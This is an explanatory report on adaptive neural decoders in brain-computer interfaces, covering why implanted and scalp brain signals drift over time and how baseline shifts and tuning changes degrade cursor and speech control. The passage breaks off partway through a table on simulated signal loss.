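# Changing brain signals and the safety of adaptive neural decoders

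## What does a neural decoder do, and what does nonstationary mean?

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into commands for a computer, a prosthesis, a synthetic voice or an electrical stimulator. Researchers have built implanted BCIs mostly for people with severe paralysis, whose brains still produce the activity needed to move a hand or speak, although the path to the muscles no longer works. The decoder is a learned rule that maps the recorded activity to an estimate of what the user intends.

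Engineers fit that rule to examples from one person over a limited time, then apply it to that person's later brain signals. They have to update decoders because the statistics of those signals change from month to month, but an update can also go wrong.

### What the electrodes pick up

There are three common ways to record brain signals. One uses an intracortical array, a small block of needle-like electrodes that a surgeon inserts into the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The most common model, the Utah array, is 4 mm square and typically has 100 silicon shanks, each 1.5 mm long (Muirhead, Layard Horsfall and colleagues, *Implanted cortical neuroprosthetics for speech and movement restoration*, 2024). Its electrodes sit close enough to neurons to detect spikes, the brief electrical discharges of single cells or small groups of cells.

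Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses electrodes on the brain's surface. Each records the summed activity of many thousands of neurons, so engineers can't distinguish single spikes and instead use the signal's power in frequency bands. Power in the "high gamma" band (70–150 Hz, for example) typically rises when the cortex underneath is active, while low-frequency power falls. The averaging loses detail, but Muirhead and colleagues note that it also makes the signal more stable.

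Electroencephalography (EEG) needs no surgery because its electrodes rest on the scalp, but they also pick up much that is unrelated to the user's intention. In *Non-Stationarity in Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Cecotti, Shah and colleagues (2025) list eye movements, muscle contractions, jaw clenching and interference from power lines, along with distortions that appear when the conductive gel dries or the cap shifts.

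### One command, from electrode to cursor

*Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click* (Singer-Clark, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole path for one man, known as T15. He has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Four arrays of 64 electrodes each are implanted in the part of his motor cortex associated with speech.

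Suppose T15 wants to move a cursor to the right. He attempts or imagines a movement, and the hardware samples the voltage on each of the 256 electrodes 30,000 times a second. Software keeps only the frequencies between 250 and 5,000 Hz, where spikes show up, and filters out noise common to many electrodes. For every 10 milliseconds of signal, it then computes 512 features, the numbers that go into the decoder. Each electrode has two features. One is the number of times the voltage crossed a threshold, which is a rough spike count, and the other is the power of the filtered signal.

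The standard cursor decoder is linear:

v = W(x − m)

Here x is the list of feature values at this moment, 512 of them for T15, and m is the list of each feature's average level. W is a table of weights with two rows, one for horizontal and one for vertical movement, and a column for each feature. The result, v, is the cursor's horizontal and vertical velocity. Each weight sets how much the velocity along one axis changes when one feature rises above its average. If every feature is at its average, v is zero and the cursor stays still.

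Working systems also blend each new velocity with the previous one, which smooths the path but makes the cursor slower to turn. They then multiply the velocity by a gain that sets the overall speed. *Principled BCI Decoder Design and Parameter Selection Using a Feedback Control Model* separates the weights, the smoothing and the gain, so an engineer can change the cursor's speed without changing W. T15's system also divides each feature by its usual spread to put spike counts and power on a common scale.

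Finding W requires examples of brain activity paired with intentions, but nobody can observe an intention directly. Singer-Clark and colleagues therefore used a prompted task. A target lit up, T15 attempted to move towards it, and they assumed he intended to go straight there. They then used linear regression to find the weights that best predicted those assumed velocities from the features.

In T15's first session, the computer moved the cursor by itself for the first 25 seconds. During this open-loop phase, the user does not see the decoder's output and so cannot correct for it. Meanwhile, the software refitted the decoder every two or three seconds and measured its error, the angle between the decoder's predicted direction and the direction of the target. Once the average error fell below 80 degrees (random guessing averages 90), the computer began to hand over control. By 34 seconds the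 error was down to 60 degrees and T15 was steering alone, and at 40 seconds he reached his first target.

From then on he was in closed loop. He saw where the cursor went and adjusted his attempt when it strayed, which changed the brain activity that entered the decoder next. This feedback is why a mediocre decoder can still be usable. It also means that tests on stored recordings can mislead, because recorded brain activity doesn't change in response to a new decoder's mistakes.

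A deep network replaces W(x − m) with a much more flexible function, built from many layers of simple operations. A recurrent network also keeps a memory of recent activity, so its output depends on recent features as well as current ones. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, replaced the linear cursor decoder in T15's home system with a recurrent network that matched or exceeded it and needed less calibration. For speech they used a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It produces probabilities for the sounds of English every 80 milliseconds, and a language model turns those into words. With these networks, unlike a linear decoder, an engineer can't look at one weight and see what a given channel contributes.

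### Two kinds of change

As before, x stands for the features, and y stands for the user's intention. P(x) is the distribution of the features, or how often each pattern of activity occurs. P(y|x) is the probability of each intention given the features. A decoder approximates P(y|x), using the activity to estimate what the user probably wants.

A change in P(x) alone, which statisticians call covariate shift, therefore cannot make a correct rule wrong. Some patterns of activity become more common and others rarer, but each still implies the same intention. When P(y|x) changes, the same activity implies a different intention, so a rule that was right last week now gives the wrong answer.

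But real decoders are only approximately correct, and usually only over the range of activity seen in training. Suppose a neuron fires faster when the user intends a faster movement, but each further increase in speed adds less to its firing rate. Calibration includes only slow movements, and over that range a straight line fits perfectly, with 10 spikes per second above average corresponding to a speed of 10. Later the user tries a faster movement and the neuron reaches 20 above average. On its actual curve that corresponds to a speed of 40, but the straight line gives 20. The neuron hasn't changed. The decoder was already wrong at that speed, but the error didn't matter until the user tried to move that fast.

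Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, make the same point about medical prediction. They conclude, perhaps surprisingly, that simpler models are not safer under this kind of shift, because a rigid model may fit only a restricted region of the data. They trained models to predict smoking from health records and tested them on people of a different age range. A flexible model beat a linear one throughout, though both did worse than when they had trained on the right age group. Giving more weight to training examples that resembled the new population helped the linear model and harmed the flexible one. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) gives a corresponding mathematical result. If the model can express the true relation, ordinary fitting already achieves the best possible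 worst-case performance, and reweighting can do better only when the model cannot express that relation.

In this report, nonstationarity means change over time in either the statistics of the features or their relation to the user's intention. Drift is nonstationarity that builds up over hours, days or longer. Others use these words differently. Cecotti and colleagues define nonstationarity as change in the signal alone, in properties such as its mean, variance or frequency spectrum. Pun, Khoshnevis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings*, complain that several such terms are sometimes used for any change in the recording and sometimes for a change in what it implies. They use "model drift" only for lasting changes in the relation between signal and intention, and count fluctuations over tens of milliseconds as noise.

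### The same two changes on one channel

Many channels in motor cortex respond to the direction of an intended movement in a simple way, which researchers describe with a cosine tuning curve:

rate = b + a cos(θₚ − θ)

Here θ is the direction the user intends and θₚ is the channel's preferred direction, the one for which it fires most. The baseline b is its average rate over all directions, and a is the strength of its response. Take a channel with a baseline of 20 spikes per second, a response strength of 10 and a preference for rightward movement. It fires at 30 when the user intends right, at 10 for left, and at 20 for both up and down. (One channel cannot tell up from down, which is one reason why decoders combine many.)

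In this example, this channel alone drives the cursor's horizontal velocity, with a weight of 0.1 and a stored average of 20. Its signal can change in two ways. In a baseline shift, the average level changes but the response to direction does not; for example, b rises from 20 to 26. In a tuning change, the response to direction changes; for example, the preferred direction turns from right to up. Each cell of the table gives the firing rate, followed by the horizontal velocity that the unchanged decoder produces from it.

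| Intended direction | Original channel | After the baseline shift | After the tuning change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 30 → +1.0 | 36 → +1.6 | 20 → 0 |
| Up | 20 → 0 | 26 → +0.6 | 30 → +1.0 |
| Left | 10 → −1.0 | 16 → −0.4 | 20 → 0 |
| Down | 20 → 0 | 26 → +0.6 | 10 → −1.0 |

The baseline shift adds a constant push of 0.6 to the right. A large enough push makes a cursor unusable, but replacing the stored average of 20 with 26 makes every output correct again. This fix doesn't work for the tuning change, because the average is still 20 and *m* is already correct. The cursor now goes right when the user wants to go up, and only a new weight will help. Tuning can also change in strength. When *a* shrinks towards zero, the channel stops carrying any information about direction.

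The example also shows that the two faults do not correspond one-to-one with the two probabilities. The baseline shift changes P(y|x) as well as P(x), since the most likely intention at a rate of 26 used to be "rightwards" and is now "up or down". Subtracting the average repairs this fault because the relation between intention and the *deviation* from average, x − m, stays the same. The tuning change is harder to detect. If the user moves equally often in all four directions, the channel produces the same mix of rates as before: one 30, one 10 and two 20s. Its P(x) is unchanged, so someone who looked only at that channel's firing rates would see nothing wrong.

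Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, give an example of each from recordings of T5, a man with a spinal cord injury. They score decoders by R², where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. In the first example, an old decoder scored −0.21 with outdated averages and 0.23 with updated ones. In the second, the old decoder scored −0.016 even with updated averages, while a decoder with new weights scored 0.53. These tests used stored data, so T5 could not steer against the errors.

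### Keeping a decoder up to date

Recalibration means refitting a decoder to newer data, and a fixed decoder is one that is not recalibrated. Fixed decoders can remain usable for months. *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control* reports that a participant with ALS used an ECoG decoder of spoken commands for three months without recalibration. "Fixed" often refers only to the weights. For example, the fixed decoder that Wilson and colleagues used for comparison still corrected its constant bias as it ran.

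Other decoders are recalibrated periodically. In the first human trial of a Utah array, every session began with training, even if the user only wanted to repeat the previous day's task. A continually adapting decoder changes during ordinary use. T15's home system uses both approaches, with a short calibration routine for the cursor each day and continuous recalibration of the speech decoder in the background.

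The updates also differ in the information they use about the user's intention. Supervised recalibration uses known intentions, usually from a prompted task that interrupts whatever the user was doing. Unsupervised recalibration works without known intentions. It may transform new neural activity until its statistics resemble those of the old activity, or infer from the cursor's path where the user was probably heading. T15's speech decoder falls somewhere in between. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) describes an earlier version that learned from unprompted sentences he had confirmed as correct by eye tracking.

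A claim that a BCI "stayed stable for a year" is therefore hard to interpret. The signals may have been steady, the decoder may have tolerated changes in them, or frequent updates may have hidden a great deal of drift. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) recommends that researchers separately report the stability of the signal, of the decoder before any update, and of the system with its updates.

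### What a failure can mean for the user

The consequences depend on what the decoder controls. T15 chose the BCI as his main way to communicate and has used it at home for more than 3,800 hours, including for a full-time job. When his speech decoder fails, he loses his preferred way of talking to his family and colleagues. A cursor decoder can select something the user did not want. In tests by Singer-Clark and colleagues, T15 picked the wrong target in 88 of 1,263 trials, mostly by clicking just outside the right one. These errors were harmless on a test grid, but a similar miss near a "send" button could send a message before the user intended.

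Muirhead and colleagues also describe interfaces that drive a robotic arm or an electric wheelchair, and others that stimulate the spinal cord or the muscles directly to move the user's own body. In these interfaces, a decoding error can cause an unwanted movement or a mistimed muscle contraction. A user can often steer a stray cursor back, but notices a wrong click or a mistimed contraction only after it has happened.

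## Why do brain signals change over time?

A feature can change because the recording, the brain or the task has changed. The recording may change because an electrode moves or its insulation cracks. The brain may change because neurons fire less or the user learns. The task may change because the user sits in another position, watches something else or imagines another movement. Any of these changes can produce a baseline shift or a tuning change, and they happen at very different speeds.

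| Timescale | Sensor | Brain | Task or context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds to seconds | Electrical signals from muscles and eyes | Random variation in spiking | A glance, or an object coming into view |
| Minutes to hours | Small movements of the array, drying EEG gel | Arousal, fatigue, medication, shifts in firing rate | A new posture or activity |
| Days to weeks | Electrodes that have moved and pick up other neurons, an EEG cap put on differently | Learning, changes in tuning | A different imagined movement |
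| Months to years | Scar tissue, worn insulation and metal, broken connectors | Damage to nearby circuits, progression of the disease | New uses for the device |

(Some causes belong in two columns. Scar tissue grows in the brain, but it also separates the electrode from the neurons.)

Researchers often can't tell from the recording alone why a signal changed. Suppose the spike count on one channel falls from 20 per second to 10. The electrode may have moved away from a neuron, so that half of the neuron's spikes no longer cross the detection threshold. Or the neuron may be firing less because the user is drowsy, or because the user now imagines moving a finger instead of an arm. The decoder receives the same number in each case. To separate the causes, researchers need other evidence, such as the size and shape of the spikes, the electrical resistance of the electrode, or a task in which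 they know what the user was trying to do.

### Milliseconds to seconds

Even a neuron whose tuning never changes gives a noisy spike count. If it averages 20 spikes per second, a 10-millisecond bin contains 0.2 spikes on average, so usually none and sometimes one. Over 100 milliseconds the average is two, but counts of one or three are common. Decoders reduce the effect of this noise by smoothing over time and combining many channels.

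Muscles and eyes also contribute to the recorded signal. A clenched jaw produces electrical activity at many of the same frequencies as the brain. The front of the eye is electrically positive relative to the back, so a sideways glance changes the voltage on nearby scalp electrodes. These artefacts are mainly a problem for EEG, but implanted electrodes can pick up interference too. Dunlap, Colachis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Classifying Intracortical Brain-Machine Interface Signal Disruptions Based on System Performance* that when a system stimulates the user's own muscles, the stimulation pulses also appear in the brain recording. They add that when someone reaches for things with a prosthesis, the mere presence of an object can alter firing rates and make the intended grip harder to decode.

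### Minutes to hours

The general state of the brain changes over minutes. In monkeys using a BCI, researchers have seen large, abrupt fluctuations in activity across motor cortex that resembled changes in arousal and occurred whether or not they helped the animal with its task. Fatigue and sedating drugs can also shift firing rates. A new posture changes the sensations coming from the body and perhaps the movement the user has to imagine.

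Perge, Homer and colleagues (2013), in *Intra-day signal instabilities affect decoding performance in an intracortical neural interface system*, measured how much the signals of three people with paralysis changed within a day. All three had arrays in the arm area of motor cortex, and each session consisted of blocks, typically two to six minutes long, separated by rests. In 84% of "units" (single neurons, or small groups that the software couldn't separate), the firing rate in at least one block differed significantly from the rest of the session. The average change was 3.8 spikes per second, or 49% of the mean rate. A few large changes account for much of that average, since half of the significant changes were below 1.2 spikes per second.

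The spikes also changed in size in 74% of units, which gave some evidence about the cause. An array is rigid, so if it moves, spikes on many electrodes should change at the same time. Perge and colleagues found this in 9 of 23 sessions, while in the others the changes were local or uncorrelated. In one recording, two neurons on the same electrode changed in opposite directions for the first 35 minutes. A fault in the electrode would have affected both in the same way, so a small movement of the tissue is more likely.

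When a unit's spikes change size, the software may stop counting them. In these sessions, a technician set a window for each unit, and the software counted only spikes whose waveform passed through it. One unit's spikes shrank by 44% in an hour and a half, until most of them missed the window and the recorded firing rate had halved. When the researchers recovered the missing spikes from the raw recording, the true rate had risen slightly, from 2.15 to 2.8 spikes per second.

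They did the same for 297 of the clearest units. Correcting the counts removed only 15% of the fluctuation in firing rates, and they attributed the other 85% to the brain or to unknown causes. But the 85% is just what remained after the correction, and nobody identified a biological process behind it. The sample also left out the least distinct units, whose rates changed almost twice as much as the others'. Some of the remaining fluctuation probably came from the task, because the participants did different things in different blocks. But rates also changed by 1.85 spikes per second, on average, between calibration and a cursor test, even though the participants imagined similar movements in both.

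To find out what such changes do to a cursor, Perge and colleagues simulated one that eight neurons controlled. They raised the average rate of one neuron, tuned to rightward movement, from 20 to 30 spikes per second, and the cursor began to pull slightly to the right. At 60 the simulated user lost control. Real cursors behaved similarly. For S3, a woman paralysed by a stroke, 56% of 108 cursor tests showed a significant pull in one direction. For A1, a man with ALS, the figure was 15% of 20 tests. (The paper's abstract gives 56% for the two together, but according to its results section the figure is S3's alone.)

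One of S3's sessions shows how much a decoder can depend on a single unit. She hit every target at first. Then the cursor started drifting to the lower left, and her success rate fell to zero before gradually recovering, although nobody had adjusted anything. One of the decoder's 26 units had lost 75% of its firing rate as its spikes sank into the background noise, and that unit's preferred direction lay along the line of the drift.

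A change in firing rate doesn't always cause a directional pull. In 107 of S3's 108 tests, at least one unit's rate had changed significantly, yet 46 of those tests showed no pull. A change in one unit's rate does little harm if the decoder gives that unit a small weight, and changes in several units can cancel each other out.

### Days to weeks

An electrode can record different neurons from one day to the next. Perge and colleagues note that a shift of less than 50 micrometres between the electrode and a neuron may change the size of the recorded spikes. A slightly larger shift can take one neuron out of range and bring another in. They cite an experiment in monkeys in which 60% of the recorded waveforms changed within 15 days. If the old neuron fired most during rightward movement and the new one fires most during upward movement, the channel's tuning has changed even though neither neuron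 behaves differently.

Learning works at this speed as well, since users adjust how they attempt a movement as they get used to a decoder.

Experiments in monkeys can largely rule out the task as a cause, because researchers can measure what the animal's arm does. *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* describes recordings from six monkeys, in datasets that each covered about 30 to 100 days. The animals' movements and muscle activity stayed generally stable while the recorded neurons changed substantially, so the cause lay mostly in the sensor or the brain.

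The most detailed human measurements come from T5, the man with a spinal cord injury whose recordings provided the previous section's two examples of a failing decoder. Wilson and colleagues analysed 73 of his cursor sessions, recorded over five years with two 96-channel arrays. They trained a linear decoder on one session, tested it on another and measured baseline shift and tuning change separately.

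For the baseline shift, they treated the decoder's output as a sum:

v = c·u + b + noise

Here v is the decoded velocity and u is an arrow of length one that points from the cursor to the target. The number c is the strength of the push towards the target when the target is far away and the user is trying hardest. The arrow b is a constant push that does not depend on the target. The normalised bias is the length of b divided by c, after a correction for any bias already present in the test session. A value of 0 means there is no unwanted push, and 1 means the unwanted push is as strong as the user's strongest push towards the target.

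The normalised bias averaged 0.24 within a single session, on data the decoder had not seen, but its median was around 0.79 between sessions one to two weeks apart. If a bias of 0.79 points to the right, the cursor moves left at only 21% of its proper speed when the user pushes left as hard as possible, and it veers 38 degrees to the right when the user aims straight up. Close to the target, where users push more gently, the bias can be stronger than the push. Wilson and colleagues judge that this would make control almost impossible until the software updates the averages.

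One study measured tuning change by writing all the weights of a decoder as one long list and calculating the angle between the lists from two sessions. Identical weights give 0 degrees and unrelated ones give about 90. The median angle was 71 degrees for sessions one to two weeks apart, but two decoders trained on different parts of the *same* session already differed by 41 degrees. Much of that 41 is probably estimation error, since every decoder learns from a limited amount of noisy data. The evidence of drift is therefore the rise from 41 to 71 degrees. This drift also reduced decoding performance, with the median R² falling from 0.39 to 0.21.

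For their simulations, Wilson and colleagues used a simple model of this drift, in which the population's tuning each day keeps a fraction α of the previous day's pattern and random change makes up the rest. After n days, the overlap with the first day is αⁿ. Fitting the model to two weeks of T5's data gave an α of 0.91 for one axis of movement and 0.93 for the other. At 0.91, about half of the original pattern remains after a week, a quarter after two weeks and 6% after a month.

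Real drift is less regular than that. When T5 used a fixed decoder in closed loop, he took 6.8 seconds to reach a target on day 14 but 3.6 seconds on day 28. His neural activity had apparently moved partway back to where it started, and a return that large would be very unlikely under the random model.

### Months to years

Inserting an array injures the cortex, and the tissue keeps reacting for as long as the array is there. Dunlap and colleagues describe the process, which begins when the electrodes tear small blood vessels. This damages the blood–brain barrier, which normally keeps blood proteins and most immune cells out of the brain. Immune cells enter and cause inflammation, which keeps the barrier leaky. Cells that normally support and protect neurons then form a sheath around the electrodes. Its thickness can vary between neighbouring electrodes, so two channels of the same array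 may age differently. In the worst cases, tissue grows around the whole array and lifts it out of the cortex.

Neurons near an implant can also survive but lose their normal connections. *Neuronal functional connectivity is impaired in a layer dependent manner* reports an experiment in mice using a single needle with 16 recording sites across the layers of the cortex and part of the hippocampus below. The researchers recorded spontaneous activity and responses to a visual stimulus. They measured how closely the timing of neurons' spikes matched the slower rhythms around them, and how closely rhythms in different layers were synchronized.

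In layers 2 and 3, near the surface, the activity of probable inhibitory cells disappeared from the recording first, within two weeks. The probable excitatory cells remained detectable, but their firing rates kept declining. Excitatory connectivity from layers 2 and 3 down to layer 5 weakened, while connectivity in the opposite direction grew stronger. The needle was a different device from a Utah array and was implanted in a mouse, so the timing may differ in people. Still, the experiment shows that an electrode can keep detecting a neuron while the circuit around it changes.

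The implanted device also deteriorates. Among arrays that surgeons have removed from people, those implanted for longer had thicker tissue growth and more damage to their materials. Connectors and cables fail for more ordinary reasons. S3's array lost many of its working electrodes after she accidentally knocked the connector on her skull against a headboard. When technicians repaired the connector of another BrainGate participant, S2, the number of working electrodes rose steeply. Dunlap and colleagues argue for sorting faults by what one can do about them. Some faults resolve on their own, some need a repair, and others are permanent. Software can compensate for only some of the permanent ones.

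The implant of Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, had a sudden fault of this permanent kind. He received the device, which carries 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, in January 2024. That May, Neuralink said that a number of threads had retracted from his brain in the weeks after surgery. This left fewer working electrodes, and his cursor control got worse. The company then changed how its software extracted and decoded signals from the remaining electrodes, and said that his performance had risen above its earlier level.

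Disease could also weaken the signal, especially in ALS, which kills neurons in the motor cortex. The evidence so far is mildly reassuring. *Long-term performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in 14 BrainGate clinical trial participants*, by Hahn, Stein and colleagues, included six people with ALS and found no clear relation between the number of working electrodes and how much the person could still move or speak. However, none of the six had become completely locked in, the stage at which other researchers have suspected a loss of signal.

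### How long do the recordings last?

Hahn and colleagues' survey is by far the largest of its kind in humans. It covers 2,319 recording sessions from 20 Utah arrays in the first 14 participants of BrainGate, the longest-running clinical trial of implanted BCIs. On average, 35.6% of electrodes were working, defined as detecting at least two spikes per second. The share fell from 41% in the first three months to 34% in the last three, over periods that averaged 2.8 years and reached 7.6. In more than half of the arrays, at least 20% of electrodes kept working through the first three years, compared with fewer than 15% of arrays in an earlier survey of monkeys.

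Individual arrays differed widely from these averages. Three declined sharply within the first year. One hardly worked at all, probably because the surgery had left its wires under tension and most of the electrode tips had never entered the cortex. Some arrays gained working electrodes over time.

Hahn and colleagues also calculated a decoding signal-to-noise ratio, because counting electrodes doesn't show whether their signals are useful. They used a linear decoder on stored data from cursor tasks to estimate the direction the user intended in each attempted movement. They split that estimate into a part pointing at the target and an error, and divided the size of the first by the size of the second. The researchers took a ratio of 1 as the minimum for meaningful decoding, and 11 of the 14 arrays with suitable data stayed above it throughout. The ratio rose slightly over time, by 0.34 on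 average. Typical arrays reached about a third of the 6.29 that able-bodied people achieve with a computer mouse.

Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, warns against overinterpreting comparisons between devices. Participant groups are small and sometimes overlap, long-term follow-up is incomplete, and researchers have examined few devices after removal. The overlap matters here because T5 is one of Hahn and colleagues' 14 participants and the only person in whom Wilson and colleagues measured drift.

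### A lasting signal with a changing meaning

Hahn and colleagues found that most arrays provide useful signals for years, while Wilson and colleagues found that a decoder can be badly out of date within two weeks. These findings can both be true because the studies measured different things.

An electrode may pick up a neuron that prefers rightward movement. If the array shifts overnight, the electrode may then pick up a different neuron that is just as active and just as strongly tuned, but prefers upward movement. The electrode still counts as working. The signal-to-noise ratio also stays the same if researchers fit a new decoder to the new day's data, because that decoder learns the new preference. Only the previous day's decoder fails, because it still decodes every increase in firing as an intention to move right.

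Hahn and colleagues tested this stability directly on the 11 arrays with a signal-to-noise ratio above 1. For each session, they calculated how strongly each channel's activity depended on the intended direction, then correlated these values between sessions. For 8 of the 11 arrays, the average correlation was above 0.6 for sessions within a month of each other. They conclude that a decoder calibrated on one day could often work on another without interrupting the user.

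This sounds more optimistic than the results from T5. A correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of roughly 53 degrees, whereas Wilson and colleagues found an angle of 71 degrees after only one to two weeks. But the two numbers are not directly comparable. Hahn and colleagues modelled how intention affects each channel, while Wilson and colleagues compared decoder weights, which also depend on how the noise in different channels is related and so can change when the tuning hasn't. Hahn and colleagues also used the power of the filtered signal, while Wilson and colleagues used spike counts. Finally, Hahn and colleagues excluded the three arrays with the poorest signals, in which tuning would have been hardest to measure.

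A correlation of 0.6 is consistent with a decoder that still works the next morning but is noticeably worse. The sessions also differed in their instructions and in the movements participants imagined, so changes in the task may have caused part of the measured instability.

### Recordings from the surface and the scalp

ECoG signals are generally steadier than those from intracortical arrays. Each electrode records from so many neurons that the combined signal hardly changes if a few of them change or if the electrode moves slightly and picks up some new ones. *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control* reported three months of use without recalibration, and found that high-gamma power rose around the start of a spoken command in a similar way during training and in each later month. Wilson and colleagues note that an ECoG decoder let someone with a brainstem stroke control a cursor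 for about a month, but that ECoG cursors transmit less information than intracortical ones.

ECoG signals do drift, though perhaps in a more convenient way. In *Flexible regulation of representations on a drifting manifold*, Natraj, Seko and colleagues recorded brain activity during simple imagined movements. If each pattern of activity is a point in a space with one dimension per feature, the distances between the points for different movements changed very little, but the whole arrangement shifted from day to day. If every point moves by the same amount, the drift is only a baseline shift.

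An EEG signal often changes as soon as calibration ends. Calibration is typically open loop, meaning the person gets no feedback from the decoder. In live use, the same person watches a cursor, tries to correct its errors and may get frustrated. This changes the visual and attentional load, which alters the alpha rhythm, a strong oscillation of about 8 to 12 cycles per second that weakens when people attend to what they see. Many EEG decoders rely on a rhythm of motor cortex in the same frequency range, and an electrode on the scalp picks up a mixture of the two. A decoder trained during calibration can therefore receive different inputs from the first minute of use, even if the person imagines the same movement.

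The recording setup also changes between sessions. An EEG cap goes back on in a slightly different place, with fresh gel and a different electrical contact under each electrode. An implanted array may move by micrometres, but an EEG electrode can easily move by several millimetres. The user may also be more tired than last time or imagine the movement differently.

### Do the brain's own representations drift?

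Representational drift is a change in how the same neurons respond while the behaviour stays the same. Researchers still dispute how much of it occurs in motor cortex. *Decoding methods for neural prostheses*, a 2014 review, describes a controversy over whether decoders need updating at all. Some studies it cites found that signals from small groups of neurons stayed stable for more than six months, while others found clear instability.

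*Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control* shows that the preferred directions of nine units in a monkey making ordinary arm movements did not change significantly over eight days. Wilson and colleagues also mention an analysis of monkey data in which fixed linear decoders performed consistently for hundreds of days. But Perge and colleagues cite experiments in which tuning curves appeared to change even during familiar movements.

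Much of the disagreement is about whether researchers are still recording the same neuron. They usually decide this by comparing waveforms, and a waveform is most likely to stay recognisable if the electrode hasn't moved, so studies of tracked neurons tend to select the steadiest part of the recording. Studies that treat each channel as a unit have the opposite problem, because they count the replacement of one neuron by another as a change in tuning. Estimation error adds to the apparent drift, as the 41-degree difference within T5's sessions shows.

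In people with paralysis, researchers also can't check that the behaviour stayed the same. They can measure a monkey's arm movement, but only T5 knew whether he was attempting the same movement in 2021 as in 2016. Wilson and colleagues suspect that recordings from humans may be less stable than those from monkeys. Because they studied only one participant, they could not rule out that T5's signals were unusually unstable.

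Individual neurons may also drift while the population keeps its structure. If ten neurons gradually come to prefer upward movement while ten others lose that preference, all twenty have changed, but the population still separates up from down equally well. Natraj and colleagues found stable distances between imagined movements, which is consistent with this explanation, but they could not have detected drift in single cells because each ECoG electrode sums the activity of so many neurons.

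## What does drift do to a user's control, and how can it be detected?

A baseline shift pushes the cursor in a constant direction, whatever the user does. A tuning change can turn the cursor away from where the user is aiming. Two simplified examples show how much of each a user can cope with. In both, there is no noise, and the user's maximum effort would move a well-calibrated cursor at speed 1.

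### A cursor that pulls and a cursor that turns

Suppose full-effort speed is normally 1 in every direction, and a baseline shift adds a constant push of 0.8 to the right, about the median that Wilson and colleagues measured after one to two weeks. At full effort, leftward movement slows to 0.2, so a target that used to take one second to reach now takes five. Rightward movement speeds up to 1.8, which makes it easy to overshoot, and upward movement veers right by about 39 degrees.

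The user can correct for this by aiming to the upper left, but cancelling the push takes 0.8 of the effort, which leaves √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 for moving up. Keeping the cursor still also takes a constant leftward effort of 0.8, which matters because many interfaces select a target only when the cursor rests on it. If the bias exceeds 1, the user can't move left at all.

If there is no bias but every decoded direction is off by an angle θ, and the user keeps aiming at the target, the cursor approaches it at cos θ times its full speed. At 60 degrees the cursor spirals inwards, approaching at half speed. At 90 degrees it circles the target without getting any closer, and beyond 90 it moves away. Unlike the bias, a constant rotation can be cancelled with no loss of speed, because a user who has worked it out can aim θ degrees to the other side and move the cursor straight to the target.

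Tuning usually changes by different angles on different channels, and when channels change independently, many of their errors cancel out. Wilson and colleagues show that under random drift, a linear decoder's output on average keeps the right direction but gets weaker, and the variance of the remaining distortion shrinks in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of channels. With hundreds of channels, random drift mostly makes the cursor respond weakly, so noise can easily disturb it. The output is more likely to rotate clearly when a few channels dominate or many change together.

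### Why success rates hide drift

If a user normally needs 2 seconds to reach a target, a rotation of θ raises that to 2/cos θ seconds, which is 4 seconds at 60 degrees and 7.7 at 75. In a test that allows 10 seconds per target, the user would still hit every target at those angles. At about 78 degrees, the time would pass 10 seconds and the success rate would drop from 100% to zero. With real noise and targets at different distances, the success rate would fall more gradually, but effort and time would still rise well before it fell.

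In *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues (2026) worked with one man, P4, to test a feature that slowed the cursor during errors. He hit nearly every target with or without it, so his success rate could hardly improve, but he found the task easier with the feature on.

Users also differ in how they respond to a bad cursor. Pun and colleagues suggest that they may push harder against a bias, briefly stop trying, or even move with the bias, hoping the software's automatic correction will reset it. Each response changes the brain activity that reaches the decoder, so researchers can't easily separate the original drift from the user's reaction to it.

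### Why recorded data can mislead

Stored recordings don't include these corrections, so a usable decoder can look useless when tested on them. Suppose the user in the two examples pushes equally often in every direction, always at full effort. The bias of 0.8 then gives an R² of −0.28 for horizontal velocity, which is worse than always guessing the average. The 60-degree rotation gives an R² of 0, the same as guessing the average. In live use, the same user could still reach every target with either decoder.

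Good scores on recorded data can be misleading too. In *Less is more*, Alcolea, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked 48 able-bodied people to control a cursor through a glove. A neural network turned their finger movements into artificial firing rates, and one of four decoders turned those into cursor velocity. How closely a decoder reproduced the movements in its calibration data had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how many targets the person hit. Stopping was difficult with two of the decoders, whose users slowed down or circled inside a target but never brought the cursor to rest there.

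The participants were healthy people using artificial signals, and the correlation pooled four very different decoders, so it doesn't prove that recorded data are useless for studying drift. *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* attributes the gap between performance on recorded data and performance in live use to sensory feedback, which changes once the user controls the device. One remedy is to simulate the user as well as the decoder. *Principled BCI Decoder Design and Parameter Selection Using a Feedback Control Model* simulated both for three people with implants, and the model predicted how their performance would change with new settings for cursor speed, smoothing and target size.

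### Lost signal and changed tuning

In a real recording, channels lose signal and change tuning at the same time. *The influence of non-stationarity of spike signals on decoding performance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) separated these changes by simulating them one at a time. The researchers took cursor movements that a monkey had made with a joystick and generated the spikes that 96 cosine-tuned neurons might have produced. Each simulation covered 11 five-minute sessions, and they repeated it 20 times. They compared decoders trained only on the first session with decoders retrained in every session.

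| Simulated change | Fixed decoders | Retrained decoders |
|---|---|---|
| Average firing rate falls from 28 to about 1 spike per second | Get worse | Get worse |
| Number of recorded neurons falls from 96 to 26 | Get worse | Get worse |
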